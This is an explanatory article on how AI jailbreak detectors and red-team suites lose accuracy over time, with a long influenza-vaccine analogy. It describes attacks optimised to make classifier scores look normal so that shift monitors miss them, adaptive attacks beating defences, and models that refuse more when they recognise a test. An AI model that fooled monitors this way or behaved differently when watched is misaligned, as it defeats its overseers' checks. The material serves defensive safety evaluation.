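Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as weekly retraining on human labels, but only because the detector had already learned enough from the first month of data. When the researchers started with one week of data and allowed 0.3% false positives, the detector missed 4.5% without retraining. Retraining on its own labels cut this to 2.7% when done weekly, but only to 4.4% when done monthly. Weekly retraining on human labels cut it to 0.2%.

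Self-training has an obvious weakness with truly new attacks. If the detector mistakes them for harmless prompts, it adds them to its training data with the wrong label. The researchers therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is written:

1. Select prompts whose answers a moderation tool flags as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
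3. Put ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, in its place.
4. Flag the prompt as a jailbreak if the new answers cover at least five categories of harm.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the self-trained detector did. But it did much better on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset, catching 51% and 79% of the attacks that produced harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. Its accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months. Active monitoring is therefore useful for finding attacks that belong to no known family, which people can then label and add to the training data.

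### How far the jailbreak data can be trusted

The study provides good evidence that a fixed detector can become outdated, but it doesn't give a rate of decay that a company could use today. The jailbreaks are old, and almost all are human-written templates that work in a single message. Attackers now also use long conversations and automated methods, which may change faster.

The evidence also comes from fewer distinct attacks than the totals suggest, because the 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat are 74 templates with different requests attached. If a template that the detector misses becomes popular, it alone can move the monthly figure considerably. The published totals also pool all the templates, so they don't show whether new templates appeared or old ones became more popular.

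The jailbreaks and harmless prompts cover the same months, which satisfies Pendlebury and colleagues' second rule, but they come from different websites, so the detector could have learned to recognise the source. Jailbreaks also make up about a sixth of the data, far more than in most real traffic. That doesn't affect the miss rate at a given false-positive rate, but it does affect self-training, in which the detector trains on its own labels. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 harmless prompts in this dataset and correctly flag nearly 3,900 jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would yield about 1,000 false flags and 100 correct ones, so most of the prompts the detector learned to treat as jailbreaks would be harmless.

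Finally, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about this detector or don't adapt to it. They attribute the changes in jailbreaks to chatbot developers, who kept training their models to resist existing ones. The 5.5% therefore measures how a detector performs over time while attackers target other defences. A detector that attackers were studying could fail much sooner.

### Retraining as a diagnostic test

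Retraining can help show why a safeguard misses new attacks. The company retrains the classifier on recent data, without changing its design or training method, and tests it on recent attacks that were not in the training data. If performance recovers, the old classifier was probably out of date. If it doesn't, the design may be unable to detect these attacks.

Suppose January's output classifier misses 48% of the harmful answers from June's attacks. The company retrains it on answers from half of June's templates and tests each version on the other half, with the threshold set to the same false-positive rate:

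| Output classifier | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|
| January's design, retrained on January's data | 47% |
| January's design, retrained on June's data | 46% |
| A design that also reads the prompt, trained on June's data | 15% |

Retraining on recent examples barely helps, but letting the classifier read the prompt does, so the problem is the classifier's design. If the second row had also been 15%, the company could have kept the design and updated the classifier more often. The first row controls for the effects of retraining itself. The company should also test every version on January's attacks. If retraining on June's data improved detection of January's attacks as much as June's, the old classifier was probably undertrained rather than out of date.

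A failure to recover can also come from bad labels. Piet and colleagues retrained three designs every week and measured the jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives:

| Design | Never retrained | Human labels | Its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fully fine-tuned | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with only a final classification layer trained | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

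The human labels show that the second and third designs can detect the newer jailbreaks almost perfectly, but an evaluator who looked only at the last column would reject both. The test therefore needs human labels and enough examples of the new family to learn from.

Testing a different safeguard design on the same attacks gives a quicker but rougher answer. Biswas tested this on indirect hijacks, a family of prompt injections. Two specialised detectors had AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.62, while a general language model instructed to look for injections reached 0.909. The general model still failed on these attacks at its fixed threshold, but its AUROC shows that they can be distinguished from harmless text.

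Detector designs also age at different speeds. *AsmRAG* (2026) compared malware detectors on samples from June 2023 to December 2024. The F1 score of EMBER, an established detector, fell from 0.948 in the first quarter of the samples to 0.905 in the last, while the score of the paper's own system fell from 0.968 to 0.951. Both ran on the same samples, so the difference in decline comes from the detectors. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even regularly retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

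### Detecting a shift in live traffic

The methods described so far compare two periods after the fact. Online shift detection is meant to raise an alarm while the change is happening, usually before anyone has labelled the new inputs.

Leong tested a monitor that uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample. Each of 800 test streams began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm on every stream, and Leong counted 86.8% of the streams as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before the switch or also sounded on a matching stream with no switch. When the monitor compared the latest 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

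Those figures make the monitor look better than it is, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless. An alarm could mean only that the classifier was correctly giving harmful prompts high scores. An alarm is a reason to label a sample of recent inputs, and only the labels can show whether the safeguard has got worse.

False alarms are a practical problem because harmless traffic varies. The monitor gave a false alarm on 4.3% of streams of uniform harmless prompts, and on 23.4% of streams from a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the alarm threshold on the mixture lowered the second rate to 2.6%, so the reference sample has to resemble the operator's real traffic.

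The monitor also misses small changes. In a simulation, it detected a change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed. Methods that add up small deviations could detect a change in 4% of the traffic, but took more than 900 prompts. Leong's results conflict on whether one of these methods, CUSUM, is usable on mixed harmless traffic. Its false-alarm rate was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another. An attack rate of one prompt in 10,000 would be far below any share tested.

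Attacks that fool the classifier are the hardest to detect for a monitor that tracks its scores, because they make those scores look normal. Leong tested 22 attacks that software had optimised against a classifier called DeBERTa. Most received scores like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A company therefore can't rely on a classifier's scores to reveal this kind of attack.

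Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, address a narrower question, which is whether a stream of attacks comes from a known method. For each prompt and each known method *k*, they calculate how far the model's internal representation of the prompt lies from the typical representation for that method. They then compare this distance with those of *n* stored prompts:

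*p*ₖ = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, *p*ₖ is 0.05, which is mild evidence against method *k*. The detector averages −log *p*ₖ over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm only if this lowest average stays high for three steps in a row. A switch from one known method to another should therefore not set it off, so it tests for new families of methods rather than changes in the proportions of known ones.

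The researchers treated each of eleven attack methods as the unknown one in turn. The detector found 45.8% of the switches to an unknown method. It gave no false alarms on 1,835 streams that each contained a single known method, and it raised an alarm on 0.6% of the switches between known methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream found 64.8% of the switches to an unknown method. Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, so the absence of an alarm from this detector is weak evidence that attackers are using only familiar methods.

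The experiment also assumes that every input is an attack and that only one attack method is in use at a time. Real traffic is mostly harmless, and its attacks come from many people using different methods at once. The company would first have to separate the attacks from the other traffic, perhaps by account, and the safeguard might already have missed the ones that matter most.

### Attackers who adapt and users who change

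A shift in the inputs isn't necessarily a response to the safeguard. The malware study of rule-based classifiers cites three sources of change in harmful software: authors fix and extend their programs, they try to evade detection, and their development tools change. Chatbot inputs can change for similar reasons. A new upload feature can lead to longer prompts, a launch in another country can add another language, and a news story can prompt questions about a dangerous subject.

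Several kinds of evidence help to separate these causes:

| Evidence | Attackers are responding to the safeguard | Users are changing for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows a safeguard update | The change follows a product launch, a news event or a new fashion |
| Individual accounts | People try variations on prompts that the safeguard has just blocked | The new prompts have no connection with earlier blocks |
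| Harmless traffic | Stays much the same | Often changes in the same way |
| Users without the safeguard | Show little change | Show a similar change |

Timing alone is weak evidence that a new safeguard caused a change in attacks, since companies often release safeguards and new features together. A staggered release gives better evidence. Suppose a company gives a new safeguard to half its users, chosen at random. Over the next month, family B's share of attacks grows from 10% to 50% among users with the new safeguard and from 10% to 45% among the others. Most of the growth would have happened anyway, and the new safeguard appears to account for about 5 points. That may be an underestimate, because attackers who learn to beat the new safeguard may share their methods with attackers in the other group.

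A second classifier can also reveal deliberate evasion. Leong used software to add text to harmful prompts until one classifier, DeBERTa, scored them as safe, then gave the altered prompts to another, Llama Guard. The two disagreed strongly on 37 of 49 prompts. When Leong added random text of the same length instead, they disagreed on 6 of 49. Disagreement between pairs of classifiers that didn't include DeBERTa did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text. A sudden rise in disagreement that involves only the company's own classifier would therefore suggest that someone is optimising attacks against it.

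Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because one attack can fool several of them. In a related experiment, Leong optimised attacks against two similar classifiers at once and fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe. Attackers can also manually find weaknesses that many classifiers share.

The company would need dated and labelled samples of live traffic to learn whether real attackers turned to family B as its testers did. The answer affects how it should test a repair. If users changed for other reasons, a recent sample that the classifier hasn't seen is a reasonable test. If attackers are adapting to the safeguard, they will adapt to the repair too, so the company should have people try to beat the new version before relying on its score.

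## Checking whether the red-team suite still measures the threat

Every comparison so far has relied on a stored suite of attacks, which can stop measuring the threat even if nobody edits it. Developers may train on its attacks, or attackers may switch to other methods. The suite may also mismeasure the threat because some of its prompts were never harmful, or because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

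### Two misleading scores

A suite's score can stay the same while protection falls. If the company had kept January's safeguard and rerun January's attacks in June, the safeguard would have scored 96% again. The company would have seen no reason to investigate, even though the safeguard stopped only 88% of the attacks its testers were using by then.

A score can also fall only because the suite got harder. Suppose the company repairs its safeguard over the summer and replaces January's 500 attacks with 500 harder ones in September. The repaired safeguard stops 410 of them, or 82%, which is 14 points below January's 96%. On the same day, the company also runs January's attacks on the same system, and the safeguard stops 475, or 95%. The system, the judge and the number of attempts are the same in both runs, so the 13-point difference comes from the change of suite. (If the attacks are independent,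 the margin of error on that difference is ±3.9 points.) Only 1 point of the fall is left to attribute to the safeguard, and that could easily be noise.

### Suites that developers have trained on or outgrown

Chouldechova and colleagues explain that running the same test twice can mislead. For example, an evaluator might score a system on a benchmark and, months later, score a new version on it without knowing that the developers have added the benchmark to their training data. The new version may have learned the benchmark's items without getting better at the task, so the two scores are not comparable.

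They also argue that a fair comparison doesn't need identical prompts. An evaluator measuring toxic speech in English and French needs the same definition for both languages but different prompts for each. By the same reasoning, the company can replace its attacks as long as it keeps its definition of harm and measures how much the replacement changes the score.

Developers can train on a suite unintentionally. A developer that patches known jailbreaks every day, like the hypothetical one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, will soon have trained on close copies of many attacks in a public suite.

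Even a suite that nobody has trained on becomes less useful as scores approach their ceiling. Suppose every version of the safeguard stops the same 450 of 500 attacks. If an update reduces the number stopped among the other 50 from 30 to 20, the overall score drops only from 96% to 94%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the top systems scored too close together to tell apart. The ceiling can be below 100%. If 5% of a suite's prompts are harmless and the judge counts any answer as a successful attack, a system that answers those prompts and stops every real attack will score 95%.

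Tests in one collection can also saturate at different times. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, and counted an answer as a pass only if two automated judges both gave it full marks. The pass rate was 92% to 94% on the saturated refusal tests but 67% on HarmBench. A company that reports a single average for such a collection will understate any change on the harder tests.

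Definitions of harm also go out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, gives the example of hate speech, whose targets and meanings change in ways that a fixed dataset can't capture.

### Prompts that were never harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues also read the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. Without any jailbreak, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, including adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or the prompts weren't harmful. The adult-content prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, and no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids answering it.

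The ten political prompts come from the same set, and only one of them clearly violates OpenAI's policy. Most are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign scripts, and don't name a candidate or a cause. A reply of "yes" with a request for details contains nothing forbidden, and a test with only one message per conversation ends there. The policy also prohibited campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups, so a generic script might be acceptable. Llama 3 answered one request for campaign material as if it were about marketing.

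The one clear violation was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused to answer it. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category. Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably call that conclusion misleading. But their count is one team's reading of ten prompts, so we can't use it to estimate how many harmless prompts other suites contain.

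Harmless prompts in a red-team suite distort comparisons over time most when the model becomes more helpful. Suppose 50 of a suite's 500 prompts are harmless and the judge counts any answer as a successful attack. An update that stops the model from needlessly refusing 30 of them will lower the safety score by 6 points, although attackers have gained nothing. To prevent this, people who know the policy should read every prompt and decide whether a full answer would violate the policy. They can move the harmless prompts to the set of look-alikes used to test for false alarms, and report results on borderline prompts separately.

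### How developers have replaced their tests

OpenAI's system cards document the replacement of a saturated safety test. In the *o1 system card* (2024), four models scored between 99% and 100% on the standard refusal test, and OpenAI was already using a harder test as well. OpenAI again used both kinds of test in the *o3 and o4 mini system card* and described the harder one as a way to measure further progress. By August 2025, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the standard test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. OpenAI also reported results on a newer set called Production Benchmarks, which consists of longer conversations that resemble real use. It designed this set to be harder, so it told readers to expect lower scores.

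OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open models released the same month, gives scores for the same four models on both sets. It is a real counterpart to the 95% and 82% in the example. These are the shares of answers that an automated judge found safe when users asked for help with illicit acts:

| Model | Non-violent acts, old set | Non-violent acts, new set | Violent acts, old set | Violent acts, new set |
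|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 69.2% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.3% | 65.6% | 100.0% | 74.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.1% | 65.8% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 57.3% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Anyone who compared the 100.0% with the 69.2% without noticing that the test had changed would think gpt-oss-120b had become much less safe. The old set also didn't show large differences between the models. All four had perfect scores for violent acts on it, but their scores were up to 21 points apart on the new set.

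For non-violent acts, the change of test lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 points and GPT-4o's by 41, so no single correction could convert every model's old score into its new one.

The harder set could also detect declines. On it, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though reviewers judged the violations involving sexually exploitative content to be of low severity. A test on which nearly every model scores close to 100% would probably miss such a decline.

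OpenAI still used Production Benchmarks in 2026. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that it built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use. They may also make newer models look better than they are, because OpenAI built the set from older models' failures. Testers introduce the same bias when they keep only the attacks that worked.

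Anthropic has changed its tests too. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of safeguards. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better resistance to prompt injection than in Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Such a comparison is sound only if the developer runs both models on the new benchmark.

### Changing the suite without breaking the series

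A company can replace a suite and still follow its safeguard over time if it does five things:

1. Keep some old attacks unchanged as anchor items.
2. Run the whole old suite and the whole new suite on the same safeguard.
3. Hold back part of the new suite as a private set.
4. Compare attacks that developers have seen with fresh equivalents.
5. Check the results against incidents in live use.

Anchor items let the company track the safeguard while the rest of the suite changes. Exam boards reuse some questions from year to year for the same reason. Suppose the company keeps 200 of January's attacks as anchors and scores them separately. The safeguard stops 190 of them in September. By December, testers have added a new attack family and the score on the rest of the suite has fallen, but the safeguard still stops 190 anchors. The new family is the most likely cause of the fall. The anchors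 should cover every older family and include some hard attacks, because a decline won't show up on attacks that every version stops.

Running both suites on the same safeguard measures the gap between them for that safeguard only. September's safeguard scored 13 points lower on the new suite. January's safeguard scored 96% on the old suite, so subtracting 13 points gives an estimate of 83% on the new one. But September's drop is also a 3.6-fold increase in attack success rate, from 5% to 18%. Multiplying January's 4% attack success rate by 3.6 gives 14.4%, or an estimated score of about 86%.

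The two runs can't show which estimate is better. If the company archived January's safeguard, it can find out by running the new suite on that version. Otherwise it should report two series that overlap in September, without joining them into one line.

A private set of attacks shows whether developers have trained on the suite. Suppose the testers wrote 1,000 attacks in September and set a random half aside before anyone used them, keeping all the variants of a template in the same half. Both halves scored 82%. In December, the half in regular use scores 90% and the private half scores 79%. The first score suggests that the safeguard improved by 8 points, but the private half shows no improvement. The gap of 11 ± 4.4 points suggests that the developers trained on the attacks in regular use or on close copies. If they also use the private half for training or for choosing between versions,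 it will lose its value in the same way.

If the company has no private set, its testers can write fresh equivalents, like the variants in the crossed test. A safeguard from before the exposure should stop the fresh attacks about as often as the original ones. If it doesn't, the two sets differ in difficulty, and the company has to allow for that difference.

### Comparing the suite with live use

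A suite can pass all these checks and still fail to predict what happens in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make such predictions for OpenAI's own models. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, and later checked the forecast against real traffic.

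They compared these forecasts with results on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, about the same as guessing.

For GPT-5.4, the method predicted how common each kind of misbehaviour would be no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same, and it underestimated one kind by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from the use of older conversations. Ordinary traffic also contains few serious attacks, so Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for rare, severe failures.

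For such failures, the company can compare the suite with confirmed incidents. Suppose investigators confirm 40 successful attacks on the live service between September and December, and 18 of them belong to a family that makes up 3% of the suite. The suite probably gives that family too little weight. The company should add attacks from it in a new, dated version of the suite and repeat the side-by-side run. But incident lists contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a period with few recorded incidents is weak evidence that the suite is complete.

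Attacks adapted to a defence succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of 12 defences, the majority of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. A high score on a fixed suite therefore does not measure how well a safeguard protects against someone who studies it.

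### Whether the model recognises the test

A suite will overstate protection if the model refuses more often when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This could also distort comparisons over time, because a new model may be better at recognising the same prompts as tests, or a new suite may look less like a test than the old one.

Open models recognise tests only moderately well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) examined 37 of them and found that 24 did better than chance, with a best AUROC of 0.714. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when requests were presented as hypothetical. On HarmBench, changing the framing had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% level. The largest effect was a 30-point rise in compliance. But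 a hypothetical request may also seem less harmful, so some of these effects may not come from recognising a test.

Some models remark in their written reasoning that they may be taking a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether this changes their behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such remarks into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks raised the refusal rate of one open model, Kimi K2.5. After Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, the models scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so counting remarks would miss this effect.

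An experiment on the open reasoning model QwQ-32B helps explain why the question is hard to settle. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 5,000 neurons, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity differed most when the model wrote about being tested. Holding those neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such remarks, and the model also refused less.

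Suppressing the neurons linked to test recognition lowered the refusal rate, but this does not prove that recognising tests had inflated it. Refusals also fell in runs where the model never mentioned a test, and its remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusing. An evaluator who suppresses test recognition in this way may therefore weaken the safeguard being measured, and the lower score would not be the model's true refusal rate.

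More realistic prompts avoid this problem. In the simulated deployments of Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests. The company could place its stored requests in ordinary conversations, remove signs of a test such as placeholder names, and run both versions of the model on the originals and the copies. If only the new version refuses the originals more often than the copies, the suite makes the new version look safer than it is. If the gap is the same for both versions, test recognition may inflate both scores, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

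## A comparable case: the 2012–13 influenza vaccine

Epidemiologists must make a similar diagnosis when a vaccine protects people less well than hoped. In the winter of 2012–13, the influenza vaccine gave weak protection against H3N2, the subtype that caused most of that season's cases in Canada. There were three rival explanations. The virus might have changed after the World Health Organization (WHO) chose the strains for the vaccine. The H3N2 strain in the vaccine might have changed while manufacturers grew it in hens' eggs. Or the vaccine might have produced too weak an immune response in many people.

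The comparison with AI safeguards is only an analogy. The vaccine stands for the safeguard, the circulating viruses for the attacks, and the egg-grown strain for a component that came out differently from its design. The immune system stands for the rest of the stack, because the egg-grown strain can't protect anyone without it. The case is useful because two research teams studied the same component in the same season and reached opposite conclusions.

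### Measuring the protection

*Low 2012–13 Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Skowronski, Janjua and colleagues, 2014) used a test-negative design. Doctors in five Canadian provinces took swabs from patients with a flu-like illness and asked whether they had received the vaccine. Patients who tested positive for influenza were the cases, and those who tested negative were the controls. If the vaccine works, a smaller share of cases than controls should have received it. All the patients had gone to a doctor, so differences in willingness to seek care affect the result less than they would in a comparison with the general public.

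Effectiveness is one minus the odds ratio. For H3N2, 66 of 395 cases and 224 of 849 controls had received the vaccine, which gives

1 − (66/329) / (224/625) ≈ 44%.

Adjusting for age, chronic illness, province and timing lowered this to 41%. The adjusted results for all the viruses were:

| Virus | In the vaccine? | Effectiveness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(H3N2) | Yes | 41% | 17% to 59% |
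| A(H1N1) | Yes | 59% | 16% to 80% |
| B/Yamagata | Yes | 67% | 30% to 85% |
| B/Victoria | No | 75% | 29% to 91% |

The intervals are wide and overlap. The last row suggests that the match between vaccine and virus is not enough to judge protection by, since the vaccine contained no Victoria strain and still seems to have worked against it.

The 41% figure may not have been a drop. *Poor Immunogenicity, Not Vaccine Strain Egg Adaptation* (Cobey, Gouma and colleagues, 2018) cites a pooled estimate of vaccine effectiveness from many studies of 33% for H3N2, compared with 61% for H1N1 and 54% for influenza B. Protection against H3N2 was therefore low compared with other influenza viruses but about normal for H3N2. An investigator who looked only for something unusual that winter could have missed a cause that was present every year.

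### The case against the egg-grown strain

Scientific American's *Mutations Explain Poor Showing of 2012 Flu Vaccine* reports that H3N2 viruses grow poorly in eggs, so laboratories combine the WHO's strain with others that grow well. Growth in eggs also favours mutations that help the virus infect bird cells, and some of these change the parts of the virus that antibodies recognise.

Skowronski and colleagues found three such mutations in the 2012–13 vaccine strain, at positions 156, 186 and 219 of haemagglutinin, the surface protein that most vaccine antibodies target. All 152 circulating viruses they sequenced matched the WHO's recommended strain at those positions.

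They then tested whether the mutations affected how well antibodies worked against the virus. For this test, laboratories infect ferrets with a reference virus, take their serum (the part of the blood that contains antibodies) and dilute it in steps. The titre is the greatest dilution that still stops a virus from clumping red blood cells. Laboratories count a test virus as meaningfully different from the reference virus if the titre against it is at least eight times lower.

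| Ferret antibodies raised against | Titre against the recommended strain | Titre against the egg-adapted strain | Titre against circulating viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended strain | Reference | Not reduced | At least 8 times lower for 0 of 132 |
| Egg-adapted strain | 16 times lower | Reference | At least 8 times lower for 129 of 130 |

This is close to a crossed test, because the recommended strain and the strain actually used in the vaccine were each tested against the season's viruses. The ferret results clearly show that the vaccine strain had moved away from the recommended strain, while the season's viruses had not. The table also shows that antibodies against the recommended strain worked equally well on the egg-adapted strain in the vaccine, so a laboratory that tested only in that direction would have missed the problem and judged the two strains equivalent.

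The circulating viruses had also mutated, but among 73 viruses that the researchers both sequenced and tested, the loss of titre was similar regardless of which extra mutations a virus had. Skowronski and colleagues therefore blamed the egg-adapted strain rather than the usual explanation, viral drift, which is gradual change in the circulating viruses.

Skowronski went further in an interview for CIDRAP's *Study: Mutations during egg step cut last year's flu vaccine effectiveness*, saying that the study was the first to show the mutations' "epidemiologic impact" in people. The study's design can't support that claim, because no group in it received the recommended strain without the mutations. It therefore could not show how much better an unaltered vaccine would have worked. The evidence that the mutations weakened protection came from ferrets.

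The results by age don't fit the diagnosis well either. Effectiveness against H3N2 was 87% in people aged 1 to 19 but 17% in those aged 20 to 49, although almost everyone received a vaccine made in the same way. Young people have had fewer influenza infections, so they should respond more like the ferrets, which had never had influenza. If the mutations were the main problem, young people should have been the least protected. However, only five vaccinated patients under 20 tested positive for any influenza virus, and Skowronski and colleagues rightly say that chance is the first explanation to consider.

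### The 2018 reply

Cobey and colleagues tested the diagnosis in two ways. First, they compared 423 H3N2 viruses from infected people in the United States whose vaccination status they knew. If the vaccine had protected against only some of the season's viruses, vaccinated people should have caught a different mix than unvaccinated people. The researchers found no significant genetic difference between the viruses in the two groups.

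That is useful evidence against the idea that a few mismatched variants caused the trouble, but it barely helps show whether the egg mutations mattered. All the viruses sequenced in Canada differed from the egg-adapted strain at the same three positions. If that was also true in the United States, vaccinated and unvaccinated people would have caught the same viruses whether or not the mutations mattered, because no well-matched virus was circulating. Cobey and colleagues also caution that the vaccinated people who fell ill may have been those who responded poorly to the vaccine.

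Their antibody test is much stronger evidence. They took blood from adults in North Carolina before and after vaccination and measured titres against the egg-adapted strain in the vaccine, the recommended strain and two representative circulating viruses. The ferret result did not carry over to people, whose titres rose about as much against the other three viruses as against the vaccine strain. Nobody's titre rose more than twice as much against the egg-adapted strain as against the recommended one. Even among the 16 people who started with no detectable antibodies to either strain, all but one ended with a titre against the recommended strain at least as high as against the egg-adapted one.

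The researchers also repeated the ferret experiment and got the same result, so the laboratory method doesn't explain the disagreement. They suggest that past exposure does. Most adults have had H3N2 infections, and the vaccine seems to have boosted antibodies they already had, which recognised features common to all four viruses. Yonatan Grad, one of the researchers, said in an interview reported by U.S. Pharmacist (2018) that the ferrets had learned to tell similar viruses apart, but people did not distinguish them.

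The size of the response varied. Antibody titres against the vaccine strain rose at least fourfold, a common standard for a good response, in only 20 of 56 adults (36%). Cobey and colleagues therefore propose that the vaccine failed to produce enough antibodies in many people.

The study has limitations. Its participants were aged 30 to 40 or 65 to 87, so it provides no direct evidence about children. Most had received an influenza vaccine in earlier years, and the study measured antibodies rather than illness.

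### From a defect to a cause

The 2018 study did not dispute the defect. The egg-adapted strain differed from the one the WHO had recommended, and ferret antibodies reacted differently to the two. But Skowronski and colleagues had not shown that the difference reduced protection in people. To show that, they would have needed to know how many vaccinated people would have fallen ill if the strain had been unaltered.

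The explanation that Cobey and colleagues prefer has the same gap. A fourfold rise in a third of adults seems low, but the study covered only H3N2 in one season. If the vaccine produced a similar rise against H1N1, or against H3N2 in years with better protection, a weak response would not explain the low effectiveness. The researchers also did not check whether the people with small rises were the ones who later caught influenza. Nobody in the study received a vaccine containing the recommended strain, so the study can't rule out that such a vaccine would have produced a stronger response to every strain. Cobey and colleagues appropriately say only that a poor response "might" explain the low effectiveness.

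The company in the running example could repeat the mistake made in the first diagnosis by blaming a real defect for too much of the decline. Suppose its engineers discover that June's output classifier reads only the first 2,000 tokens of an answer, whereas January's read all of it. They write 100 answers that become harmful only after that point, and the classifier misses 90. But when they remove the limit and rerun June's attacks, the number that succeed falls only from 100 to 96. The limit therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 8 points by which the update worsened performance against those attacks. The engineers' first test used answers written to trigger the defect, just as the ferret test used animals without any immunity that could hide the effect of the mutations.

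The same kind of defect can matter in one setting and not in another. Cobey and colleagues accept that egg adaptation probably played a large part in 2016–17. The mutation in that season's vaccine restored a feature of older H3N2 viruses that many adults had been exposed to, so the vaccine boosted antibodies against a feature the circulating viruses no longer had. Few people had been exposed to a virus with the 2012–13 mutation at position 156, so there was no earlier antibody response for the vaccine to misdirect. An investigator who knew only that both strains had mutated in eggs could not have predicted the difference.

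### What later studies add

Skowronski and De Serres (2018) answered the reply two months later in a letter to the same journal, *Role of Egg-adaptation Mutations in Low Influenza A(H3N2) Vaccine Effectiveness*. Later reviews have often repeated the original finding. For example, *Subtype H3N2 Influenza A Viruses* (2022) describes the 2014 paper as the first to link low H3N2 vaccine effectiveness to egg adaptation rather than drift.

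*Egg-adaptive mutations of human influenza H3N2 virus are contingent on natural evolution* (2022) reports from laboratory work that the change at position 186 does not significantly affect how antibodies recognise the virus. The change at position 156 is therefore more likely to have mattered, as Skowronski and colleagues had thought.

Egg adaptation is also a common problem. *Strain Matching of Seasonal Influenza Vaccines and Emergence of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Resistance* cites an analysis of the years 2002 to 2018 in which egg-grown H3N2 vaccine strains matched fewer than a quarter of circulating viruses in 55% of seasons, compared with 4% of seasons for strains grown in mammalian cells. Egg adaptation might therefore help explain why H3N2 vaccines usually do badly, but its presence in one poor season is weak evidence that it caused that season's result.

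The closest human test of swapping the component is a comparison of cell-grown and egg-grown vaccines. *Relative Vaccine Effectiveness of Cell- vs Egg-Based Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine* used a test-negative design with more than 30,000 American patients a season. People who received the cell-based vaccine had lower odds of testing positive than those who received the egg-based vaccine, by 14.8% in 2017–18 and 12.5% in 2018–19. If the 2017–18 advantage had applied to H3N2 in 2012–13, effectiveness would have risen from 41% to about 50% (1 − 0.59 × 0.852 ≈ 0.50). That would be a worthwhile gain, but about half of the infections would still have occurred.

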